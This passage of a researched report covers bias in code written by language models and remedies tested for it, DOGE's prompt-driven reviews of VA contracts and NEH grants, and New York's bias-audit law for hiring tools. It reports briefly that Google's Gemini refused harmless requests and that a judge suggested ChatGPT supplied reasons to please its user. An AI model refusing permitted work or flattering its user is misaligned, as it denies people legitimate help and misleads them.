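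Gemini's code also scored worse on a standard measure of maintainability when the prompt described the user. The effect was largest for inexperienced developers from Spain and Brazil. Some of it may occur because Gemini tends to add greetings and comments in the user's language, which makes programs longer. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant effect on the same measure.

The researchers tried five ways of describing the user and chose the one that affected the models' responses most, so the effects in ordinary use may be weaker. Their results also concern the quality of the code a user receives, not whether a model would write a different hiring rule for a woman than for a man.

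### Which models the tests cover

Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or old. SocialBias-Bench has results for four models from 2024 or earlier. Bui and colleagues tested ten models, nine of which are open models with at most 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count gives a model's size). Sun and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters.

A model's size alone does not predict how biased its code will be. Liu and colleagues found that larger models wrote more biased code, with rates in one family rising from 9% to 63%. Bui and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, used sensitive attributes most often, the one with 14 billion used them least often, and the largest, with 72 billion, was in between.

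Current models also usually reason at length before they answer, unlike many of those tested. Sun and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the rate fell from 56% to 7% in the largest model and rose from 60% to 64% in the smallest. A leading model could plausibly resemble either.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on decision code. The models wrote all the programs in response to researchers' prompts, and no study examined code that a bank, employer or university was using. The reported rates therefore don't measure how often biased code is used on real applicants. That also depends on how developers word their requests, which columns their data contains and whether anyone removes a line about marital status before the program goes live.

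## Reducing bias in code written by language models

A developer can delete a line about marital status from a loan function, but only after noticing it. Researchers have tested several ways to make language models omit or remove such lines themselves. These methods change the prompt, the reasoning a model writes before its code, the finished code, or the way several AI agents divide the work. The largest reductions in bias mostly came from telling the model exactly which attributes to avoid, so someone must already have listed them.

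### Asking for fair code

Bui and colleagues tried three increasingly precise instructions. The first told the model to avoid biased code, and the second told it not to use sensitive attributes. The third listed the attributes to leave out, including race, sex, age, city and region. They tried the third instruction on only four models. The table shows how often a given sensitive attribute appeared in those models' programs for learned rules.

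| Model | No instruction | "Avoid bias" | "No sensitive attributes" | Attributes listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 99% | 97% | 91% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 83% | 59% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79% | 74% | 38% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 86% | 57% | 4% |

Across nine models, the general request barely changed the averages, which went from 60% to 58% for if-then rules and from 89% to 90% for learned rules. Prohibiting sensitive attributes lowered the averages to 47% and 66%, and also asking the model to think step by step lowered them to 41% and 58%.

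The gap between the two kinds of program remained, even though the models recognize sensitive attributes about equally well in both. For example, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it had left out a person's favorite color and favorite prime number because they were irrelevant, but it kept race and foreign birth despite the instruction.

The success of the list suggests that part of the problem is identifying which attributes count as sensitive. In the recognition test, every biased program used at least two sensitive attributes, so a model could pass by identifying race without recognizing that the researchers also counted city as sensitive. CodeGemma, by far the smallest of the four models, still often used the attributes when the prompt listed them.

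Chen and colleagues got an even better result from GPT-4o by naming the protected attribute and explaining what "protected" means. The bias rate was zero for all nine combinations of task and attribute, including age in income predictions, where it had been 99%. But their test doesn't count a function as biased if it changes the decision for 10% of people or fewer. The example prompt names only sex, and the results don't show whether functions written with that prompt relied more on age.

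Showing the model examples is less reliable. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, a prompt with several examples raised GPT-4's bias rate from 60% to 69%, possibly because the longer prompt mentioned sensitive attributes more often. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o three functions that had already passed their test as examples. In functions that predict income, the examples alone lowered the rate of age bias from 99% to 92%, and step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 89%. Examples that included an explanation of which attributes to use lowered it to 6%. However, the examples solved the same task the model was given, so it could copy much of the answer, and a developer who already has unbiased functions for a task has little need to generate another.

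### Reasoning before writing code

A prompt can get older models to reason before they answer, as current ones usually do. Across the nine models Sun and colleagues tested, reasoning lowered the average bias rate from 64% to 40%, but average code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59 on a scale of 0 to 1. The quality score comes from a standard tool that checks for errors and poor style without running the program.

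Most of the reduction in bias came from three models whose code became much worse.

| Model | Bias rate without → with reasoning | Code quality without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 78% → 21% | 0.47 → 0.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% → 18% | 0.80 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56% → 7% | 0.83 → 0.47 |
| Average of the other six | 60% → 52% | 0.73 → 0.74 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that some models prioritized fairness over code quality. Another possibility is that the test gave credit for broken programs, because a program too incomplete to give anyone points would probably count as unbiased.

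Rabbi and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts usually made bias worse. They asked four models to reason step by step and to consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness." A second version of the prompt added the persona of "a fair and impartial code developer."

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step by step | Step by step with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 73% | 69% |
| codechat-bison | 40% | 56% | 49% |
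| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% | 37% | 49% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28% | 26% | 25% |

The 37% for Claude 3 Haiku may be a copying error, since its bias figures for the step-by-step prompt exactly match those for the ordinary prompt in the study's temperature experiment. The increases for GPT-3.5 and codechat-bison are large and statistically significant. Rabbi and colleagues think reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes and reinforces them.

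The difference in models between the two studies can't fully explain their disagreement. Rabbi and colleagues tested older models not trained to reason at length, yet models of that kind improved the most, on average, in the study by Sun and colleagues. The tasks differed more than the models did. Sun and colleagues showed each model an unbiased function and asked for a similar one that scores people, in a prompt that did not mention fairness. Rabbi and colleagues gave no such example in their benchmark, SocialBias-Bench, and asked for a single yes-or-no condition.

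How a study counts programs that don't run could matter just as much. Rabbi and colleagues leave them out. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 60 of them biased, and reasoning then breaks half of the biased programs and half of the unbiased ones. Of the 50 that still run, 30 are biased. The bias rate is still 60% if the broken programs are left out, but it falls to 30% if they count as unbiased. Neither study scored the same programs both ways, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement this explains.

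### ProbeDebias: correcting the reasoning

Sun and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, judge whether each piece of reasoning was biased, and found that biased reasoning was often followed by biased code. But biased code could also follow fair reasoning. The function that gave an extra point to men and to members of minorities came after reasoning that warned against disadvantaging certain groups.

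Their remedy, ProbeDebias, corrects the reasoning before the model writes the final code:

1. The model writes its reasoning.
2. ProbeDebias adds a fixed sentence, "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes," and measures how easily the model could have predicted it.
3. If the sentence was easy to predict, a second model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the reasoning. It removes any step that depends on the sensitive attribute, keeps the relevant evidence and shortens the text.
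4. The first model receives the new reasoning as if it were its own and writes the code.

The second step works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A sentence that fits the preceding text gets high probabilities, and one that contradicts it gets low ones. The measure is called the loss:

loss = −(average logarithm of the probability of each word)

The loss is 0.22 if the model gives every word in the added sentence a probability of 0.8, and 3.0 if it gives each word a probability of 0.05. ProbeDebias flags reasoning with a loss below a set threshold. To widen the difference in loss, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model using the reasoning that GPT-5.1 had labelled. The detector caught 86% of the biased reasoning, and 90% of its flags were correct.

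In five models that were already reasoning, ProbeDebias lowered the average bias rate from 56% to 9%, while code quality barely changed (0.77 before and 0.76 after). Two of the best prompts from *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* lowered the rate to about 20% but damaged the code more. Much of ProbeDebias's benefit came from shortening the reasoning. In Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, shortening alone lowered the rate from 58% to 30%, removing the biased steps alone lowered it to 27%, and doing both lowered it to 9%.

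The method reduced bias much less on unfamiliar tasks. Sun and colleagues applied it without retraining to 32 tasks from SocialBias-Bench, which included new attributes such as religion and marital status. The share of biased programs fell from 60.0% to 54.4%. With 320 programs in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time, even if the programs were all independent. The 83.73% reduction therefore applies to the kinds of tasks and attributes on which the researchers trained the detector.

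### Testing the code and sending it back

Another approach is to run paired tests on the finished code and return any failures to the model. If the bank's loan function failed on marital status, the testing program would report the failure to the model, prompt it for a new version, and test that version.

*Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* reported in 2023 that a step-by-step prompt without test results lowered GPT-4's bias rate from 59.88% to 32.34%, while the same prompt with test results lowered it to 4.79%. *Bias Unveiled* repeated this feedback process over three rounds with GPT-3.5, and the bias rate fell from 61% to 29%, then 15%, then 9%.

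The test results helped because the models often failed to detect bias in their own code. When GPT-3.5 was shown biased functions it had written in the 2023 study, it detected the bias in only 19% of those biased by age and 12.5% of those biased by education.

These rates are low partly because the researchers graded the repaired code with the same kind of test whose results they had given the model. Any bias the test can't detect is neither corrected nor counted. In the 2023 study, the test cases included nobody over 65, so a function that refused everyone above that age could have passed. Repairs can also alter the rest of a program. When the researchers checked ten repaired functions by hand, three no longer did their original job.

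Chen and colleagues used separate AI agents, language models assigned particular roles, to check and repair code. One agent wrote a function, and a program measured how many people received a different decision when their protected attribute changed. A second agent used that figure to decide whether the function was biased, and a third revised any function judged biased, for up to five rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first rounds. In income predictions, bias by sex fell from 78% to 4%, but bias by age fell only from 99% to 47%. This may be because the second agent could accept a function if it judged the use of age reasonable.

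### Dividing the work among agents

Rabbi and colleagues tested whether a team of agents would write fairer code than a single agent, even without test results. They used FlowGen, which gives copies of GPT-3.5 the roles found in a software company. In its "waterfall" version, a requirements engineer describes what the program should do, an architect designs it, a developer writes it and a tester checks it. In the "scrum" version, the agents first discuss the task in a meeting.

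| Team | Biased, of programs that ran | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 36% | 97% |
| Scrum | 31% | 92% |
| Waterfall | 24% | 86% |
| Waterfall without the tester | 21% | 74% |
| Waterfall without the architect and tester | 33% | 74% |
| Waterfall without the requirements engineer and tester | 37% | 62% |

Rabbi and colleagues compare the waterfall team's 24% with the 61% that GPT-3.5 scored with an ordinary prompt. The lone developer's 36% is a fairer comparison because it comes from the same system and settings. Compared with the lone developer, the team reduced bias by about a third, although fewer of its programs worked.

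The researchers credit the requirements engineer, who decides which facts are relevant before anyone writes code. The results for smaller teams fit this explanation but also show that the engineer needs the architect. Without the architect and the tester, the rate was 33%, close to the lone developer's rate.

The waterfall team's bias rate rose from 24% to 31% when every agent's instructions included "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias." Rabbi and colleagues suggest that when all the agents are responsible for fairness, none acts on it. But each team wrote only one program per task, and two equally biased teams would differ this much by chance about 8% of the time. The result is good evidence that the instruction didn't help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

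The Fairness Monitor Agent is a group of agents that checks code without running bias tests. Before the developer starts, one agent reads the task description and sorts the available facts into required and restricted. It restricts anything the task does not clearly need, on the grounds that a missing fact will cause a visible error, while an unnecessary sensitive attribute may go unnoticed. After the developer writes the code, a second agent compares it with the list and a third rewrites it if necessary, for up to three rounds.

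The developer's first versions were biased in 48% of cases, and the three rounds of repairs lowered this to 28%, 22% and 17%. The list seems to have had little effect at first, since FlowGen's lone developer had a bias rate of 36% without one. The repairs had more effect, with bias by age falling from 28% to 3.5% and bias by race from 2.9% to 0.3%.

Almost all the remaining bias concerned employment status, for which the rate fell only from 22% to 17%. Rabbi and colleagues think the checking agent accepted this bias because employment is connected with income. The checking agent is also GPT-3.5, so it may treat an attribute as relevant for the same reasons the developer did.

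The researchers also report that functional correctness, measured as the share of attributes the code handles as intended, improved from 76% to 84%. Leaving out a sensitive attribute counts as correct, so part of this improvement is the same reduction in bias counted again. The measure doesn't cover whether, for example, a function sets a sensible income threshold.

### What the remedies need in practice

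Every remedy except a general request for fairness requires deciding which attributes are unacceptable. Developers decide when they list the attributes in a prompt, and researchers decided when they wrote the tests and trained ProbeDebias. The Fairness Monitor Agent uses a language model to infer the attributes from the task description. None of these methods looks for proxies, and neither do the bias tests.

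Some remedies are also hard to use outside a laboratory. ProbeDebias needs access to the model's internal probabilities and permission to attach an add-on, which companies that use a closed model through its provider usually don't have. Returning test failures works well for if-then rules, but a program for a learned rule would need retraining after every repair. The agent teams are slower and more expensive than a single prompt. Rabbi and colleagues estimate that FlowGen made about 20 calls to the model per task and the Fairness Monitor Agent about 15. They tested both only with GPT-3.5, and a stronger model might need fewer repairs or benefit less from a team.

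None of the six studies tested a remedy outside a benchmark. Bui and colleagues propose an automatic check that would warn developers when code contains a sensitive attribute, before they put it into use. The developer could then name that attribute in a new request. A general reminder did little to reduce bias among the Columbia engineers, but this warning would identify a specific fault. Based on the experiment with listed attributes, the new request would probably work with a capable model. No one has yet tested whether developers would act on the warning.

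## Plain-language instructions to AI models: an image generator and two US government reviews

AI models can also follow rules that exist only as a plain-language instruction or a habit from training, so developers have no line of code to delete. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after introducing it. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that the app's images had misrepresented the race of historical figures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) apologized on Google's behalf for pictures that were inaccurate or even offensive. He explained, as quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, that Google had tried to make the app show a wide range of people but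 "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Varying people's appearance makes sense for a picture of a doctor but not for one of a particular king. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

Google's problem came from tuning the model, but a written prompt can fail in the same way. When a prompt doesn't define a word, such as "likely" in the bank's instruction, the model relies on how people used that word in its training text.

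In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used prompts of this kind in two reviews of US government spending. DOGE was an office President Trump had created to cut costs, and Elon Musk ran it at the time. One review covered contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and the other covered grants for research and public programs in the humanities.

### The contract review at Veterans Affairs

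In February 2025, Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA, which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for military veterans, had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work there on March 17. On his second day, he finished the first version of an AI tool for reviewing the contracts, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica obtained the code and results, and reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable," Lavingia's word for contracts the VA could cancel.

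The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The first time, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. The second time, it decided whether the contract was munchable. ProPublica also published an analysis of the prompts, based on interviews with experts in AI and government purchasing. The table shows what three of the instructions left for the model to work out.

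| Instruction | What the model had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spare contracts that directly support patient care | How close to the patient the work has to be | Flagged internet service for VA offices |
| Flag work that VA staff could easily do themselves | Whether the VA had enough staff | Flagged more than 500 contracts |
| Flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | What counts as DEI | Flagged very few contracts |

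The word "direct" caused the most problems. Almost all of the model's explanations included some version of "direct patient care." It flagged one internet contract because connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care." This is true, so the model had not misunderstood the word. But a hospital also depends on a lot of work that never touches a patient, and the prompt gave the model no information about which of that work the VA needed. The model even flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

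The instruction about work that staff could do themselves had a different flaw. The VA had a hiring freeze, and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Even if the model was right that a VA employee could do a contractor's work, there might have been no employee free to do it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies the government's use of AI, pointed out that contractors can do some of this work more cheaply, and that moving it in-house could take staff away from patients. Lavingia agreed that some of the work might be better left to contractors.

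Other terms in the prompt were just as open to interpretation. The model had to consider whether equipment was "critical" and whether a price was "reasonable," but the prompt gave no information about what the government normally pays. Waldo Jaquith, a former Treasury official, thought even a person would find the question about prices hard to answer.

Some instructions also conflicted. One was apparently meant to protect contracts for audits and legal compliance, but the model flagged many of them because it classified them as "soft services," which the prompt treated as expendable. It flagged one contract even though its own output described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing. In ordinary code, the way the programmer combines two conflicting conditions determines which one applies. In a prompt, unless the author sets a priority, the model determines which instruction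 applies, and the result may vary from run to run.

### What the model could not see

The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. OpenAI's newer models could read more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. The limit probably explains why the instruction about DEI had so little effect, since the experts thought the opening pages of a contract were unlikely to mention DEI.

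For one contract, the model wrote "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract. It then flagged the contract on the grounds that nothing showed a link to essential medical procedures and that the services were presumably administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients in bed, at VA medical centers, including three sites in Maryland. It described the lifts as critical safety devices. A careful employee would have looked for the missing pages, but the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel, much as Robodebt treated a recipient's silence as proof of a debt.

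The model also listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the error was almost a thousandfold. According to ProPublica, the model sometimes copied an unrelated number from the page, and sometimes the file was an outdated version of the contract. At $34 million each, those contracts would have totaled about $37 billion. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same number more than a thousand times.

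The mistake was to use a language model at all, since public databases already listed the correct amounts. Vague wording did not cause the error, because "total contract value" is a clear enough term. Lavingia said that VA staff later fixed the wrong values.

### Corrections in one direction

The prompt included a numbered list of corrections based on earlier runs. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that a previous version was not "aggressive enough." ProPublica found that every correction of a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged by mistake.

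Correcting only one kind of error can make a rule look better while it gets worse. Suppose 100 of an agency's 1,000 contracts are wasteful. The first version of a prompt flags 60 of these and 90 contracts that the agency needs. The people who wrote it study the 40 wasteful contracts it missed and add broader instructions. The new version flags 90 wasteful contracts and 270 necessary ones. They see misses fall from 40 to 10, but unless they also check the flagged contracts, they will not notice that the share of correct flags has fallen from 40% to 25%.

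### The defense of the tool

Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and suitable software. He told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says." He gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and said no contract was canceled "without human review." The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent." He said that contracting experts and senior staff examined each contract several times before a decision, and that the VA would not cancel services for veterans without a contingency plan.

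The numbers partly support this defense. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. There may have been more, because the VA had released few details about the nearly 600 contracts it said it had ended. A contract's presence on the list doesn't prove that the tool caused its cancellation, since officials might have chosen it anyway.

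It is less clear whether the human review was any good. Many people at the VA said they could not see who made the final decisions. In the months before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had been choosing contracts to cancel, and staff sometimes had little time to defend them. One recalled having only a few hours, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, about 40 words. A reviewer under those conditions could correct a wrong dollar amount but would struggle to explain why a hospital needs a certain machine. Reviewers with more time do not always help either, as shown by the doctors who could override Optum's risk score.

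The tool did have one advantage over many automated systems, because outsiders could read its rule. Lavingia published a version of it in March 2025, with Musk's permission. Contractors wrote to him to ask why they had lost a contract or how to avoid losing one. The experts found most of the prompt's faults by reading it, just as a reader of a plain description could have found the fault in Robodebt, but they needed the results to see how the model had applied the word "direct".

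### How DOGE sorted the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds historical research, museum exhibitions, documentaries and similar projects. In early April 2025, DOGE canceled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. Scholars' associations and individual writers sued. Much of what is known about the cancellations comes from Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, which draws on internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

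The agency's own staff made the first selection. Trump had issued executive orders against funding DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology." The staff went through every grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated its connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked with grants or in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes," including "Black," "gay," "tribal," "immigrants," "equality," "citizenship" and "melting pot." He sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants," and later admitted these labels were subjective.

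The keyword list was a one-sided, hand-written rule. None of the words quoted in the ruling refers to white or heterosexual people, so a search for them would flag a history of Black soldiers but not a history of white soldiers, even if both books covered the same questions. The list was also crude, because a word like "citizenship" could match an ordinary civics course. But its meaning was fixed, so anyone could check whether a description contained a listed word and get the same result.

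### The question for ChatGPT

Fox next looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable." He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

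The words "relate at all" set the lowest possible threshold and also changed the question. The executive order targeted programs that provide or advance DEI, but a project can relate to DEI without promoting it. For example, the correct answer for a book arguing against diversity programs would also have been "yes."

ChatGPT answered "yes" for *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The table compares its explanation with those for some other projects.

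| Project | Why ChatGPT connected it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Fiction about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers | It explores Jewish writers' response to the Holocaust and themes of memory and resilience |
| Exhibition at a whaling museum | It would create an inclusive experience |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates historic architecture and culture |
| Edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
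| Preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings | It shares cultural heritage |

These answers do not follow any single definition of DEI. The anthology seems to have qualified because it was about a minority, and the whaling exhibition probably because its description contained the word "inclusive." The last three projects qualified because they dealt with history or culture, as almost every humanities project does. Even if a written definition had been too broad or too narrow, Fox could have checked the answers against it.

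The format of the answer may have made things worse. A language model writes one word after another, so if it has to begin with "yes" or "no" and doesn't reason beforehand, it gives its answer before it writes any explanation. The explanation then justifies the answer instead of leading to it. That could be why the reason for flagging the Roman laws has no visible connection with diversity.

McMahon offers another explanation, that ChatGPT guessed Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but the ruling cites no test of it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "no." The question was so broad that its breadth alone could explain most of the strange answers.

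One of the "no" answers allows a rough paired test. ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, explaining that recognizing their contributions was in line with DEI. It did not flag a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war, because that project "focuses on veterans." McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The two descriptions differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker than a proper paired test, which Fox could have run in a minute. But ChatGPT's explanation supports her conclusion. When asked, Fox said he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT's idea of DEI from discriminating by race.

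ChatGPT's answers could also only add grants to the list, because Fox used it on those that the staff had cleared. When a case fails if either of two reviewers objects, their mistakes add up. Suppose the staff wrongly flag 10% of unrelated grants, and ChatGPT wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Together they flag 37%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37

If Fox had also asked ChatGPT the question about the grants that the staff rated "high," and had spared those for which it answered "no," some of the errors would have canceled out.

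### How much the labels mattered

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in the final lists, which marked 1,057 of the canceled grants as related to DEI. That number therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT said "yes." It does help to show how much difference a label made. According to McMahon, DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be among those kept. This gives approximate figures for the two groups:

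| | Canceled | Spared | Share canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| Not marked as DEI | about 420 | about 40 | about 91% |

The totals come from different lists and may not match exactly, but about nine in ten grants that nobody had connected with DEI were still canceled.

This was because officials had a broader aim. On March 12, the day he and Fox first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent them a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years and noted that the unspent $322 million "can presumably be clawed back." Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chairman, testified that the goal was to start again with "a clean slate." The grants officials kept were mostly for archives, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

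A better prompt would therefore have produced more sensible labels but saved few grants, because people decided to cancel nearly everything. With a strict definition of DEI, the whaling museum would have moved from the first row of the table to the second, where its chance of survival was about 9%. The undefined term caused the odd explanations and removed that small chance for those projects.

At the VA, the prompt probably had more influence over which contracts were at risk, because the department was cutting only a small share of its contracts. If it can end 600 out of 76,000, the order in which reviewers see them could matter a great deal. But people at DOGE had also decided, before the model processed any contracts, that cuts should come from work outside direct patient care.

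On April 1 McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects whose explanations made clear that they had nothing to do with DEI, but added, "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and McDonald, the human reviewer, had no power to change the result. Nobody had told him that the explanations came from ChatGPT, and he later testified that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for the task. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters with his name at the bottom.

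### The court's ruling

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful for three reasons. They violated the right to free speech, because the government had withdrawn money from private scholars over views it thought their work expressed and over their association with the previous administration. They violated the guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. And Congress had never given DOGE any power over the agency's grants.

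The government argued that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech and that a new administration may set new priorities. McMahon accepted both points for future grants, within the limits set by Congress. But these grants had already been awarded, and Congress had written no rule against DEI for the agency to apply. The law directs the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars and institutions.

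The government also tried to separate itself from ChatGPT by suggesting that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. In its account, Fox had used ChatGPT only to extract information from the descriptions. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step." This argument partly explains how the errors arose, since Fox did not ask ChatGPT to flag Jewish writers and may never have expected it to flag a Dutch house.

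McMahon rejected it, comparing it to the excuse "The devil made me do it." She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument." DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and decided what would happen to grants that received a "yes." Fox had copied the explanations word for word into the lists. Neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

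Fox's testimony weakened the argument further, because he defended ChatGPT's reasoning as his own. One canceled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. ChatGPT had connected the film to DEI because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race." He gave a similar reason for a film about Jewish women in slave labor during the Holocaust. DOGE had announced in May 2025 that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes," so ChatGPT did not invent the criterion.

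The ruling also states, as a more general principle, that an AI system's classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them in an official decision. This would apply even if an official read every answer carefully and overruled some of them. The principle seems right, because otherwise an agency could escape responsibility by asking a vaguer question, which leaves more for the model to decide, and then blaming the model.

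The accuracy of the labels made no difference to the free speech claim, because a grant that did promote DEI had the same protection as the whaling museum's. The flawed prompt made the government look careless, but it would have lost the case even with a perfect prompt.

The prompt did help the other side prove it. According to McMahon, ChatGPT's explanations showed that it had flagged hundreds of grants only because they involved a certain race, sex or other protected trait. An official who rejected grants one at a time might have left no such record, just as the old selectors at St George's left nothing like the program's 15 points. But the record was hard to get. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. The use of ChatGPT emerged after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

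McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from using them to redirect the money. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, and noted that a claim for payment might need a separate suit in another court.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In August, the judge ordered 2.5% of the grant money set aside for possible lawyers' fees, after the plaintiffs had asked for 15%. The case was still open in late August.

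## Bias audits and discrimination law for hiring software

The scholars who sued over the humanities grants won partly because DOGE's spreadsheets recorded how it had chosen the grants. Job applicants screened out by software rarely have such a record, and may not know that the employer used software. New York City has tried to solve this with Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools tested for bias and to publish the results. In California, rejected applicants are using older discrimination laws to sue Workday, which supplies hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations.

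### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The city's rules limit this to tools for which a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights, so the law doesn't cover purely hand-written rules. It might not have covered the program at St George's, because Franglen adjusted the weights himself.

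The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or drawn from other evidence.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or distribute the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

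The audit compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Hispanic women and white men. It doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks good workers. The law sets no maximum gap between groups, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the result, although it may then face a lawsuit under other laws.

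### How to read an impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths" guideline that American agencies adopted in 1978 for spotting possible discrimination in hiring.

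A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out. Three hypothetical employers show why.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men, 50 women | 20 (40%) | 15 (30%) | 0.75 | Luck alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time |
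| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) | 0.75 | Luck would almost never produce this gap |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 950 (95%) | 850 (85%) | 0.89 | The tool rejects women three times as often as men |

In the city's own worked example, a single selection can greatly change the ratio for a small group. The imaginary tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such swings, but then nobody checks how the tool treats the smallest groups.

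A large gap in selection rates may be lawful even if it isn't due to luck. A hospital that hires only licensed nurses will reject more people from any group with fewer licenses. In American law, an employer can defend a requirement that puts one group at a disadvantage by showing that it is necessary for the job. The applicants can still win by pointing to an equally good method that does less harm. The impact ratio only compares selection rates, so it can't show whether a requirement is necessary or whether such an alternative exists.

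Auditors use a different calculation for tools that score candidates without selecting them. They find the median score and compare the share of each group that scored above it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 18 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a ninth of men's. The audit would miss this disparity because it only compares how many people in each group scored above the median, while most employers care about the top of the ranking.

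### Few published audits and little enforcement

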